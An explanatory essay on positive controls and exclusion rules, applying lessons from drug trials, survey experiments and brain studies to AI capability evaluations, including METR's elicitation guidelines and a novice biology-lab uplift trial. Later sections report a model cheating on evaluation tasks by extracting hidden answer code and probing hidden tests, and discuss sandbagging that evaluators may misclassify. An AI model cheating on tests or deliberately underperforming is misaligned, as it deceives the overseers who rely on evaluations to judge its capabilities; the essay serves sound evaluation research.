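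FDA therefore asks that similar past trials have regularly distinguished effective treatments from ineffective ones, and that the present trial match them in its patients, doses, other medicines, outcome measures and timing. The margin by which the new drug may be worse than the old one cannot exceed the smallest effect that the old drug would reliably have. This approach works for many infections, in which treated patients recover far more often than untreated ones. It often fails for depression, because nobody can say how large an effect the old drug will reliably have. In that case, a trial is informative only if the new drug beats whatever it is compared with.

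Response rates in depression trials depend heavily on the trial's design. On average, 65.4% of patients respond to active drugs in trials that compare two or more drugs without a placebo. The figure is 57.7% when such trials include a placebo arm, and 51.7% when a single drug is compared with placebo. One possible reason is that patients and doctors expect more improvement when they know that every patient is getting a real drug. The constancy assumption concerns the advantage over placebo, which also varies. Judging by the average rates, this advantage is about 17 points in trials of one drug and about 13 points in trials of two or more.

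An AI evaluator makes the constancy assumption when arguing that a procedure will elicit an ability from this year's model because it worked on last year's. The FDA's two requirements suggest that this argument needs a record of the procedure working reliably on earlier models and evidence that nothing relevant has changed. The second is hard to supply because a new model may respond differently to the same procedure.

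### Planting a known effect

Some medical researchers who lack a suitable positive control make their own. They study drugs using insurance claims and health records, where doctors rather than researchers decided who got which drug. Patients on different drugs may therefore differ in age, illness and many other ways, and researchers need to know whether their statistical adjustments have removed the effect of those differences.

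*A systematic approach to improving the reliability and scale of evidence* (Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues, 2018) compared 17 depression treatments on 22 health outcomes in four insurance databases, producing 17,718 hazard ratios. A hazard ratio of 2 means an outcome occurs at twice the rate on one treatment as on the other. To check its method, the study used 52 negative controls, which are outcomes that none of the treatments should cause, such as an ingrown nail. The true hazard ratio for these is 1, so a method that regularly finds a different value is biased.

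Real positive controls were harder to find, for three reasons. For a given pair of treatments, there may be few outcomes that one is known to cause and the other is not. Even when such an outcome exists, researchers may not know the exact size of the effect, which often differs between populations. And doctors who know that a drug causes a problem take steps to prevent it, so the effect in the records no longer matches the effect of the drug.

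Schuemie and colleagues therefore planted effects of a known size. They started with a negative control, such as ingrown nails, and fitted a model to predict from patients' records who was likely to develop the condition. They then added simulated cases among patients on one of the two treatments, favouring those with a high predicted risk, until the true hazard ratio was 1.5, 2 or 4. A sound analysis should recover that ratio. With 52 negative controls and three effect sizes, they could create up to 156 positive controls for each pair of treatments.

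The prediction step keeps the check from being too easy, as it would be if the cases were planted at random. If older patients get more ingrown nails and one drug goes mostly to older patients, age distorts the planted cases in the same way as the real ones, and the analysis has to remove that distortion.

The controls also let the researchers correct their confidence intervals. They measured how often a 95% interval contained the known answer, then adjusted the intervals so that about 95% of them did. For the risk of stroke on duloxetine compared with sertraline, the correction barely changed the hazard ratio, from 1.13 (interval 0.81 to 1.61) to 1.11 (0.77 to 1.62). It had a larger effect across the whole study, raising the share of comparisons on which the four databases largely agreed from 58% to 83%.

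Planted cases cannot reproduce a bias that is missing from both the records and the negative control. One result in the same study looks like an example. Five randomized trials had found that bupropion causes less sexual dysfunction than some other antidepressants. Yet in one database, the corrected estimate was a 43% higher rate of decreased libido on bupropion than on sertraline, with an interval that excluded equal rates. Schuemie and colleagues suspect that the patients on bupropion differed in ways the records did not capture. Guidelines recommend bupropion to people who have sexual side effects on other antidepressants, so some of these patients may already have had the problem. The negative control, ingrown nails, would not reveal this bias because doctors don't consider nails when choosing an antidepressant.

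Hwang, Quiroz and Gallego (2022), in *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios*, ran simulations in which they knew the true effect. Empirical calibration brought confidence intervals closer to 95% coverage in most scenarios, but did not consistently remove the bias from the estimate itself. It worked much better when the controls had the same source of bias as the outcome, although unsuitable controls still helped a little.

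Researchers still use synthetic controls, sometimes in a weaker form. *Real-world performance of large-scale propensity score adjustment strategies* (2026) uses 160 negative controls and the same three effect sizes, but it analyses each negative control first and then shifts the resulting estimate by the chosen amount. This avoids simulating patients, but an analysis cannot miss an effect added to its output, so the check reveals less about whether the method would find a real one. Similarly, when researchers hide an ability in an AI model, it should be at least as hard to elicit as a natural one.

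### Dropping people who fail a check

Researchers who run survey experiments often include a manipulation check, a question asked after the treatment to see whether people took it in. Some then drop everyone who fails, which amounts to a control filter applied to people. *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check* (Aronow, Baron and Pinson, 2019) found 59 articles and 36 dissertations that had done this. It argues that researchers should generally avoid dropping people this way, because it can undo the randomization.

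In one survey experiment, people read an invented news story about either economic decline or prosperity and then said which one it described. Their answers partly reflected what they already believed about the economy. To see why that matters, suppose 100 people read each story, and half of each group are optimists and half are pessimists. Whichever story they read, 80% of the optimists and 20% of the pessimists approve of the government. Approval is therefore 50% in both groups, and the story has no effect.

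Now suppose 20 optimists fail the check after the gloomy story and 20 pessimists fail it after the cheerful one. If the researcher drops them, the gloomy group has 30 optimists and 50 pessimists left, and approval is 42.5%. The cheerful group has 50 optimists and 30 pessimists left, and approval is 57.5%. The cheerful story then appears to raise approval by 15 percentage points.

Each group lost 20 people, so comparing failure rates would not have revealed the problem. Aronow and colleagues prove more generally that equal failure rates do not make exclusion safe, because different kinds of people may fail under each treatment.

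Excluding people who fail a check can also hide a real effect. Aronow and colleagues repeated a survey on whether Americans would support a nuclear strike on an Al Qaeda weapons laboratory. The nuclear strike always had a 90% chance of success, while the conventional strike had a 90%, 70% or 45% chance, depending on the version people read. The original researchers had dropped everyone who failed a check on how the two options compared, and reported clear majority support only in the 45% version. When the analysis of the repeat included all 2,733 participants, support was practically the same in the 70% and 45% versions. Many of those who failed the check had read a moderate gap in effectiveness as a large one and reacted accordingly.

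Excluding people who fail a check is harmless if the check comes before the treatment, because the treatment cannot then affect who passes. It is also harmless if each person would pass or fail a later check regardless of treatment. Researchers can't confirm this second condition from the data, though unequal pass rates between treatment groups would rule it out. Even when exclusion is harmless, the result applies only to the sort of people who pass.

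Researchers who have already excluded people can calculate a range for the effect among those who would pass whichever treatment they received. For each of two groups, they divide the other group's failure rate by the group's own pass rate to get the share of its passers to trim. They trim the highest outcomes to get the lower limit and the lowest outcomes to get the upper limit. If 20% fail in each of two groups, they trim a quarter of the passers. If 20% fail in each of five groups, the share reaches 100%, so they can't calculate any limits from the data.

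The same bias can arise when an evaluator compares a model's performance with and without new tools and drops runs in which a control task failed, because the tools may affect which runs are dropped. Running the control task before adding the tools avoids this bias but doesn't show whether the tools worked. It is safer to run the control task with the tools in place and report all the runs.

### Language-model help in a biology laboratory

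These ideas apply directly to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 used the internet alone, and the other 77 used the internet plus the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, which removed one likely cause of blocked answers. Participants had eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt five tasks that together represent the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using materials chosen to be safe.

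The main endpoint was completing the three core tasks, which four people in the language-model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with a large reduction in the success rate or with more than a doubling of it.

Neither group received help known to work. The researchers blocked email and messaging, and staff gave no technical instruction, so the trial had no equivalent of the old drug in a three-arm trial. A third group could have had help from an experienced biologist. If 40% of that group had finished, the trial would have shown that good help can make a difference within eight weeks, and the language-model group's failure to do better would be stronger evidence that the model gave little help. If only 6% had finished, the likely explanation would be that eight weeks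 was too short for almost any help to make a difference. But a trial that could detect the benefit of a biologist's help could still miss a smaller benefit from a model.

Two features of the trial partly make up for the missing group. First, before learning who was in which group, the researchers lowered one success threshold to a fifth of its original value, to match what their own staff achieved. This is somewhat like a reference solution, since it shows that trained people could reach the target, but not that a novice with good help could reach it in time. Second, the language-model group succeeded at the cell culture task about six days sooner (P = 0.02). A difference is evidence of assay sensitivity, but this one concerns a single task, and the researchers made many comparisons without adjusting for their number.

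The trial was too small to detect anything but a large effect on the main endpoint. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with language models. Five people finished in the internet group, so the language-model group would have needed 13 finishers for a significant result under the test the researchers used. If the true rate in the internet group was 6.6%, the true rate with language models would have had to be about 20%, roughly triple, for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By Hong and colleagues' figures, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%.

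The trial by Hong and colleagues also includes an analysis that excludes participants after randomization. On cell culture, 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant (P = 0.025).

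Participants stopped or continued attending after treatment had begun, and those who found their assigned tools useless may have been more likely to stop. The groups may therefore no longer be comparable, even though exactly 64 people remained in each. Applying Aronow and colleagues' trimming method to these figures puts the effect between about 3 points in favour of the internet group and about 45 points in favour of the language-model group, before allowing for chance. Those are worst-case limits, and the true effect is probably near the middle. The comparison of all 153 participants is more reliable, and Hong and colleagues treat it as primary.

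The researchers also fitted one statistical model to all five tasks. In this analysis, language models multiply a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by an estimated 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches that of the main endpoint by coincidence.) The estimated probability of any benefit is 85.5%. This analysis is more informative than the main endpoint, but the researchers chose it after seeing how few people had finished, and it generalises from only five tasks to a "typical" one.

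Hong and colleagues conclude that mid-2025 models did not substantially increase completion of complex laboratory work but were associated with a modest benefit. The language-model group got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and Hong and colleagues say the pooled estimate likely rules out an average benefit above 2.6 times. That is a fair reading, but "did not substantially increase" is too strong for the main endpoint alone, where a doubling would probably have gone undetected.

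Hong and colleagues also acknowledge that poor elicitation may have held the participants back. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models, yet 40% of the language-model group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, and heavier users did no better than light ones at cell culture. They warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst-case risk, because the trial measures how much those models helped novices with brief training, and because newer models and better tools keep arriving.

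## Software tests and model audits with a control built in

Unlike Hong and colleagues' trial, several studies from 2026 build a positive control into the test and specify what happens to a result when the control fails. None of them tests a dangerous ability, but their rules are explicit enough to work out how each rule affects the results.

### Passing a test by doing nothing

A coding agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software that gives the model its tools, passes it files and limits what it may do. In *Doc2Harness*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 19 models each write three complete harnesses from a specification, then ran 328 tests on each harness. In these tests, a script replaced the language model and issued the same commands each time, so differences in the results came from the harness.

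Some of the tests check that a harness blocks certain actions, such as using its file tools to reach files outside the agent's workspace. One test puts a symlink (a file that redirects to another file) in the workspace that leads to a file outside it. The script then has the harness open the symlink with its read tool. The harness passes if the outside file's contents do not appear in what it sends to the model.

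A harness will pass if it blocks the forbidden read, but also if its read tool cannot read any file at all. Ge and colleagues call the second case a **vacuous pass**. Similarly, a model with a broken command line won't break into a network, even if it has the skill to.

Each positive control in Doc2Harness keeps the scripted session and the files of its test and changes only the input or the tool. Ge and colleagues use three kinds:

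- A **channel control** has the read tool open an ordinary file, whose contents must then appear in what the harness sends to the model. This shows that the tester is looking in the right place.
- A **same-form control** opens the same symlink from the command line, which the rule about file tools does not cover. The outside file's contents must come back, which shows that the link works.
- A **reverse control** has the read tool open a symlink that points inside the workspace. A harness that refuses every symlink passes the original test but fails this control.

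The symlink test needs only the last two, because a successful reverse control also shows that file contents reach the model. These controls match their tests much more closely than an easy task would, because very little changes between control and test.

If a control fails, Ge and colleagues record every test that depends on it as a failure, whatever the test's own result, so the rule can only lower a score. Of the 328 tests, 130 depend on at least one control. The most widely shared control, which checks that an outside symlink is readable, covers six tests. A harness that fails that control loses up to six passes, or 1.8 percentage points. The models' average scores run from 27.4% to 53.1%, with a mean gap of 1.4 points between adjacent models in the ranking, so a single bug that recurred in all three of a model's harnesses could move the model down a place.

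Discarding tests whose controls fail would be worse than counting them as failures. Suppose a harness is so broken that it fails every control, but it passes 80 of the 198 tests without controls. Under Ge and colleagues' rule, it scores 80 out of 328, or 24%. Discarding the other 130 tests would raise its score to 80 out of 198, or 40%, which is above the real average of 38%. Counting the tests as failures also means every model is scored on the same 328 tests.

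The rule is still too harsh in some cases. Suppose a harness's read tool works and blocks outside symlinks, but its command line crashes. The same-form control fails, and the harness loses passes it earned, even though Ge and colleagues reason that once a control has failed, a pass in its group "can only be vacuous". A harness that also confined its command line to the workspace would lose those passes too, despite being stricter than the rule requires. "Unknown" would be a more accurate verdict for both harnesses.

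Applying this rule to a dangerous-capability evaluation requires reversing the labels, because the good outcome there is for the model to fail. The equivalent rule is to keep treating the model as capable until a working test shows otherwise.

These controls also guard only against undeserved passes. All 57 harnesses failed the same 56 tests. Those tests may be hard, or they may reject correct work. Running them on a harness known to meet the requirement would show which.

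### Showing that a test can be passed

A test is uninformative if nothing can pass it or if everything can. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) faced the first problem in *STEERCHECK* with a demanding test of activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector (a list of numbers) to its internal activity while it runs. Their main audit concerned a vector meant to make the open model Qwen3-14B less sycophantic. It tested whether the effect was specific to this vector or whether many others would have done much the same at an equal dose.

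To pass, the vector has to beat three families of comparison vectors. The first is purely random. The second is random but confined to the directions in which the model's activity varies most. The third uses the same training examples as the real vector, with their labels flipped at random. The vector must beat each family both on its average effect and on its effect near the bottom 5% of test questions, and it must pass all six comparisons at the 1% significance level.

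The anti-sycophancy vector failed. Its average effect beat the first two families but not the third, and on the weakest questions it beat none of the three. Luo and colleagues argue that a negative audit is "uninterpretable until the gate is shown to be passable", so they present their positive controls before the audit, although they ran the controls afterwards.

Even a perfect vector would have failed the first screen at the 1% level. The screen used only 100 comparison vectors per family, so the smallest p-value any vector could reach after correction for multiple comparisons was about 0.03. The main audit used 320 per family.

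As a positive control, Luo and colleagues chose a vector that makes a model continue English text in French. It passed the test in both models they tried, Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A vector for reducing toxic language, included as a comparison, passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. These three passes show that the test can be passed.

However, none of the three passes was robust to a small error in one of the test's assumptions. The comparison with flipped labels assumes that, if the labels carried no information, each training example would be equally likely to point either way. Luo and colleagues relaxed this assumption slightly by setting a sensitivity parameter, Γ, to 1.10. On the usual definition of Γ, that allows a chance of about 52% instead of 50%.

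The French control was also easier than the audit. It used 512 test questions where the audit used 128, and switching languages is a less subtle change than becoming less sycophantic. Its success shows that some vector can pass, but it doesn't show that a good anti-sycophancy vector would have passed on only 128 questions.

Luo and colleagues also ran a closer check, using artificial vectors with a known degree of alignment to the direction that raises the anti-sycophancy score fastest, where 1 is perfect alignment and 0 is none. A simplified version of the average-effect comparison detected these vectors at an alignment of 0.20 but missed them at 0.15, which is close to the real vector's alignment of 0.154. The simplified version used fewer comparison vectors and a different threshold, so it is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the audit could easily miss an effect of the size it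 was meant to find.

One problem is that the vectors with flipped labels often resemble the real one. About a quarter of them had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with it (1 means the same direction, and 0 means unrelated). Only four of the 320 had a larger effect than the real vector, and all four had a similarity above 0.8. They are like a placebo group in which some of the pills contain the drug, so a vector whose effect is no larger than theirs may still be doing something specific.

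Luo and colleagues therefore conclude only that their negative result failed to establish specificity, not that specificity is absent. They also acknowledge that they don't know how sensitive the full test is, because the artificial vectors calibrated only the average-effect part. I would give that limitation more weight than the three passes.

### When the control itself is broken

A failed control may mean that either the test or the control itself does not work. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* reports enough detail to distinguish the two, at least partly, for the test in which researchers remove a feature from a language model to check the word they used to label it.

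The positive control starts from the word. The researchers calculated the direction in the model's activity that most directly raises the model's score for that word. Removing this direction should damage predictions of the word more than other predictions. If the difference is clearly positive, the test has detected the control. If it is negative, removal has had the wrong effect. The researchers tried this at two layers of each of two small open models:

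| Model and layer | Control directions | Detected | Wrong effect | Real features supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia-160M, layer 4** | 94 | 79% | 0% | 24% |
| **Pythia-160M, layer 8** | 110 | 100% | 0% | 54% |
| **Pythia-410M, layer 16** | 102 | 55% | 19% | 58% |
| **Pythia-410M, layer 8** | 99 | 7% | 93% | 42% |

The researchers treat the control as valid only where fewer than 10% of the directions have the wrong effect. Only the two Pythia-160M settings meet that criterion. In those two, the test detected about 184 of 204 directions (90%), compared with about 247 of 405 (61%) across all four settings.

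There is a good case for the exclusion. In the bottom row, removing the direction usually damaged the chosen word less than other words, so these directions were not known positives and it would be unfair to count them as misses. The last column supports this, because the test confirmed the labels of 42% of real features in a setting where it detected only 7% of the controls. If 7% were its true detection rate for features, there would have to be six times as many correctly labelled features as features tested, which is impossible. Evidently the control was broken and the removal test worked at least some of the time.

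For the same reason, dropping that setting altogether would discard useful evidence. The test supported only 2% of the comparison features in that setting, which had similar activity but different labels, so the 42% is informative. But the researchers have no way to interpret the features that failed.

The 90% figure still depends on the choice of settings, as the paper acknowledges. The same score determines both whether the control is valid and whether the test detected it. If 93% of directions have a negative score, the test cannot detect more than 7%, so choosing settings with few negative scores raises the highest possible detection rate. A poor removal test could also produce negative scores. The rule would then treat the control as invalid and exclude the settings in which the test was weak.

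The 90% figure comes from two settings where the control worked, so it is a poor forecast for a third. It may be too high even for those two, because the researchers estimated the control directions on the same text they used for the test. It would be fairer to judge validity by a separate measurement. For example, the researchers could add each direction to the model's activity and check whether the chosen word became more likely, before using removal to measure detection.

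In *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back*, Zhang and Yao (2026) describe a control that nearly led them to abandon a good dataset. They were studying brain recordings from 31 people listening to music, and had decided to stop if any of four preliminary checks failed. The check for a brain response to the start of a sound failed. It covered only the first 300 milliseconds, but the response peaked at 452. It also compared that window with later periods when listeners were giving ratings and the recordings were noisier. After Zhang and Yao fixed both problems, the response was clear (p = 0.0001).

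Repairing a control after it fails is risky because a researcher can keep adjusting it until it passes. Here the repair seems justified because separate checks on timing and electrode position also passed and Zhang and Yao disclose the change. They also withdrew results from a different dataset, of skin conductance in 94 people, after finding that no participant passed both of its controls.

### Passing controls and too few trials

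Zhang and Yao then tested whether each listener's brain activity could predict that listener's own ratings of the music. With 31 listeners and eight rating scales, they ran 248 tests. Nine were significant at the 5% level, fewer than the 12 or so expected by chance, and none remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

The controls behind this null result look excellent. For each listener, Zhang and Yao checked whether the recording could predict how far into the session a trial fell, which should be possible because alertness and electrode contact drift over time. It could for 26 of the 31 listeners, and for 29 after they removed eye movements from the recordings. The number of significant links to the ratings fell from 13 to nine after the same cleaning. Finding fewer links with a more sensitive analysis would normally be persuasive evidence that there was little to find.

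But each listener had rated only about 30 excerpts. Zhang and Yao tested their analysis on simulated data containing associations of known strength. With 30 trials, it detected a correlation of 0.4, a substantial link between brain activity and mood, only 10% to 13% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take 314 trials per person, and detecting a correlation of 0.2 at the same rate would take 1,364. Zhang and Yao conclude that their analysis is uninformative about correlations below roughly 0.5, and that a null result can be uninformative even when the controls pass.

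The control passed because drift over a session is a strong effect, with an average correlation of 0.57 between predicted and actual position. It verified the recordings and the software, but it could not show that 30 trials were enough to detect a weaker effect.

A second dataset shows the same problem with real responses from 75 people, who each heard about 240 tones. The brain certainly responds to a tone, and Zhang and Yao detected the response in 72 of the 75 people when they used all the trials. With only 30 trials per person, the detection rate fell to 53%, and for the change in heart rate after a tone, it fell to 23%. Zhang and Yao recommend that anyone who reports such a null result publish, alongside the positive controls, a calculation of the study's sensitivity based on its actual measurements.

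## METR's rules for which failed runs count

METR's March 2024 guidelines for elicitation were an early attempt to settle in advance what evaluators should do with each kind of failed run. One option they included was to count a broken run as a success, which is the dangerous-capability equivalent of the Doc2Harness rule.

METR wants the final score to reflect what a model could do after a plausible amount of further work, because the people who might misuse the model can do that work too. Active elicitation also makes it harder for a developer to adjust the model to fail the evaluation's particular tasks while keeping the underlying ability.

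Evaluators use a development suite of tasks to improve the prompts, tools and training, and run a separate test suite only at the end. They can stop developing once they have dealt with every easily fixed fault and every other major cause of failure. If new causes keep appearing, fixing the five most important ones is enough. In its wider guide to these evaluations, METR hopes a small, experienced team could do all this within a month.

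### Spurious failures, real failures and trade-offs

A **spurious failure** is unrelated to the model's underlying ability, and a bug fix or a little training would prevent it on almost any task. METR's examples include refusals, crashed test environments, and prompts that cut off the instructions.

A **real failure** has no obvious fix. The model might reason wrongly about a difficult technical idea, or fail to use information from earlier in a long task.

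A **trade-off** failure is easy to fix on one task, but the fix may cause problems on others. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of tokens on a long task, but it might make more mistakes on other tasks if it checked less.

Evaluators correct spurious failures even on the test suite. They try to overcome real failures during development, but don't correct any that remain on the test suite. They can handle trade-offs in either of these ways.

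Bad habits are hard to distinguish from missing skills. METR suggests that a habit is spurious if an attentive person without special expertise could spot and correct it, and if the model keeps making the same mistake in the same direction. For example, a model that always assumes tasks are easier than they are has a bad habit, while one that misjudges them in both directions probably lacks a skill. This test handles sandbagging badly, because if a model fails on purpose by making a subtle technical error, evaluators will probably classify the failure as real and leave it uncorrected.

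METR warned that it had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed by experiment that the three categories are natural clusters. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". Two teams could test the categories by independently sorting the same failures, fixing the ones they call spurious, and checking whether the fixes work on other tasks.

### Ten runs under each treatment

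If a run on the test suite fails spuriously, the guidelines allow evaluators to fix the fault and rerun the task, patch the fault and let the run continue from that point, or count the run as a success.

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks. It succeeds on three, has real failures on three, and runs out of tokens on one because it checks its work too carefully, which is a trade-off. The other three runs fail for spurious reasons. With no correction, the score is 30%. The spurious failures might turn out like this:

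| Spurious failure | Fix and rerun | Patch and continue | Count as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Refused at the first step** | Fails | Fails | Success |
| **Received only half the instructions** | Succeeds | Succeeds | Success |
| **Crashed while submitting a correct answer** | Fails | Succeeds | Success |
| **Score on all ten tasks** | 40% | 50% | 60% |

The first two treatments give different scores because a fresh attempt at the crashed run can fail, even though the interrupted one had already found the answer. If the evaluators also treat the trade-off as spurious and count it as a success, the score rises to 70%. Evaluators can therefore follow the guidelines and still score the same ten runs from 40% to 70%. A control filter that discarded the three broken runs would give three out of seven, or 43%.

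Rerunning only the broken runs gives an accurate score on average if faults occur at random, but too low a score if they mostly affect runs that were going well. Suppose a model's true success rate is 50%, and a bug crashes half of the runs that reach a correct answer. Out of 100 runs, 25 succeed, 25 crash and 50 fail. If the evaluators fix the bug and rerun only the 25 crashed runs, about half of those succeed, and the score is about 38%. This is too low because all 25 would have succeeded without the bug, and the 50 failed runs don't get a second attempt. Rerunning all 100 runs would avoid this.

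Either patching the 25 crashed runs or counting them as successes would give the correct 50%. But counting broken runs as successes can badly overstate ability when the faults occur early. A model that refused every task at the first step, for example, would score 100%.

### Why exclusions may not lower the score

METR states that evaluators should not try to lower the total score by choosing which runs to exclude or repeat. If the score falls significantly after they exclude or repeat runs, METR treats the drop as evidence of gaming. Without this rule, a developer that wants a low score could look for faults only in the successful runs, repeat those, and keep any failures that result, even though each decision might look reasonable on its own.

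The rule biases scores upward. Suppose a model's true success rate is 40%, and an honest evaluator has to repeat all ten runs because of a fault that didn't affect the results. The second score is as likely to be lower than the first as higher, so if the evaluator always reports the higher of the two, the reported rate will average about 49%. In a safety test, overestimating a model's capability is less dangerous than underestimating it.

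METR also requires stronger evidence to discount a success than to correct a failure. Evaluators who suspect a spurious success should change and rerun the task only if there is a clear bug, or if a new test with people shows that the task has become significantly easier. They need specific evidence to exclude a task because the model memorised the solution, such as long verbatim quotations from a published answer, and an unusually high score is not enough.

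Despite the upward bias, the final score may be too low. METR acknowledges that its procedure will overestimate a model if evaluators wrongly treat failures as spurious, but that it may underestimate one if a fixable limitation never shows up as a specific failure.

### Positive controls in the guidelines

METR asks evaluators to run the whole procedure on a known-positive reference model, such as GPT-4, and check that the score is about what they would reasonably expect. METR planned to specify the expected score after a full trial run, but the guidelines give no number, so evaluators have to decide what is reasonable. GPT-4 is also an easy control for a modern evaluation. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that GPT-4 could complete only programming tasks that take a person up to about four minutes.

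METR also suggests trying the procedure on a password-locked model, which has a deliberately hidden ability, and checking that the lock does not change the final score. This is the only control in the guidelines designed for a model that deliberately underperforms, and METR does not firmly require it.

Another check uses the easy tasks already in the test. A model's success rate should be close to 100% on the easiest tasks and fall towards zero on the hardest. If it does badly on the easy ones, the elicitation may be at fault. But the earlier logistic-curve calculation showed that weak elicitation can sharply cut success on hard tasks while barely affecting easy ones. METR also says the model should follow instructions and use tools at least as well as models from previous generations, and this comparison can help here.

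Finally, evaluators should state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. METR would ideally have another team look for one afterwards. That is a more demanding test than any of the controls because it uses the actual model and tasks, but its result may come too late to affect a release.

### AISI's protocol

METR's guidelines mostly cover what to do when runs fail, while AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, focuses more on experimental design. In its checklist, AISI tells researchers to establish an appropriate baseline, choose a specific type of analysis and run a pilot study. If a model scores 30% with a new prompt, researchers need to know how it did without that prompt to tell whether the prompt helped. A pilot can expose a broken tool before it spoils an expensive run.

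The checklist also covers **distribution shift**, in which the development tasks differ from the test tasks, and **data leakage**, in which information about the test gets into the development work. Leakage usually makes a model look more capable than it is. Distribution shift can make it look less capable, because prompts fitted too closely to the development tasks may lower the model's performance on the test. To check for this, METR's guidelines recommend that evaluators ideally try a less closely fitted agent on the test if the development score is much higher than the test score.

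AISI tells researchers to find and fix egregious failures, but its summary of the protocol has no rule for scoring the runs where they occur. An evaluator could follow the summary and still have to choose between the 40% and the 60% in the example above.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) draws on AISI's protocol and recommends using two to five tasks for exploration, 70–80% of tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. It was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. The network calls these figures a rule of thumb. Its guidance is for automatically graded tests of models, though it notes that many of the practices also apply to agents.

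Reserving so many tasks for tuning weakens a negative result. If an evaluator has 100 tasks and keeps 25 for the final evaluation, a model that fails all 25 could still have a success rate of up to 11% on such tasks, at 95% confidence. The extra tuning may still be worthwhile, since running more test tasks wouldn't make up for poor elicitation.

The network also recommends comparing results on the exploration tasks with scores that the developer or others have published. This works as a positive control, but with only five tasks it would catch a serious breakdown and could easily miss a moderate loss of performance. Suppose the published score is 80%. A working set-up would get three or fewer of the five tasks right about 26% of the time, and a faulty one with a true success rate of 50% would get at least four right about 19% of the time.

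### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of the **50% time horizon** of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The result varied by a factor of more than 20 depending on the counting rule. To measure time horizons, METR records how long people take to complete a range of software tasks. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits an S-shaped curve relating an agent's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. An 11-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 11 hours, however long the agent takes.

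METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests.

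The estimate depends on how METR counts those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Count as failure** | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| **Discard** | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| **Count as success** | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Its standard method counts cheating as failure, but the result then depends heavily on which cheating attempts METR detects. The method also assumes that the model would have failed an honest attempt, and nobody knows whether that is true. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several informative long tasks, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as success gives a figure far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

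Differences in scoring rules can change a model's time horizon substantially because the success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. In its November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes, so the success rate falls from 80% to 50% as tasks become more than five times as long. If a more lenient rule raised the success rate on tasks of 2 hours 42 minutes from 50% to 80%, and shifted the rest of the curve to match, the 50% horizon would rise to about 15 hours.

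Cheating had a smaller effect on the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max result because cheating was much less common. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and METR confirmed cheating in 14 of them. Counting those 14 as failures lowered the estimate from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. METR had tested the monitor on known examples of cheating by other models, and the monitor caught 95% of them. This test is a good use of a positive control, though the monitor might do worse on a new kind of cheating.

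METR also identified seven flawed tasks by reviewing failed runs. Removing them raised the model's estimate by about 28%, to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR calls this procedure highly biased because reviewing only failures would miss flaws that had helped the model. Removing the same tasks raised the estimate for GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model, by a similar proportion, so the exclusions hardly affected the comparison between the models.

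Under the 2024 guidelines, the remedy for a success caused by a clear bug is to fix the bug and rerun the task. None of the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from doing this. Reruns would have been the most informative option, although a model that cheats this often may find another bug. Without them, the result is best reported as a range from about 11 hours to more than 270, with further statistical uncertainty at both ends.

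METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and development. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of other leading models. It was reasonable for METR to give the time horizon little weight, since the test was uninformative.

Some of the uncertainty comes from a shortage of hard tasks. Lee reports that METR's interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving little evidence of where its ability ended. METR added much longer tasks in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks should help, but they won't settle how to count an attempt in which the model cheated.

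### How METR checks for sandbagging

METR has published several ways of looking for sandbagging, which lowers a model's score, unlike cheating, which raises it. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two that were used for GPT-5. An AI system reviewed the model's written reasoning for signs of strategic underperformance, and OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about whether anything could make the results misleading.

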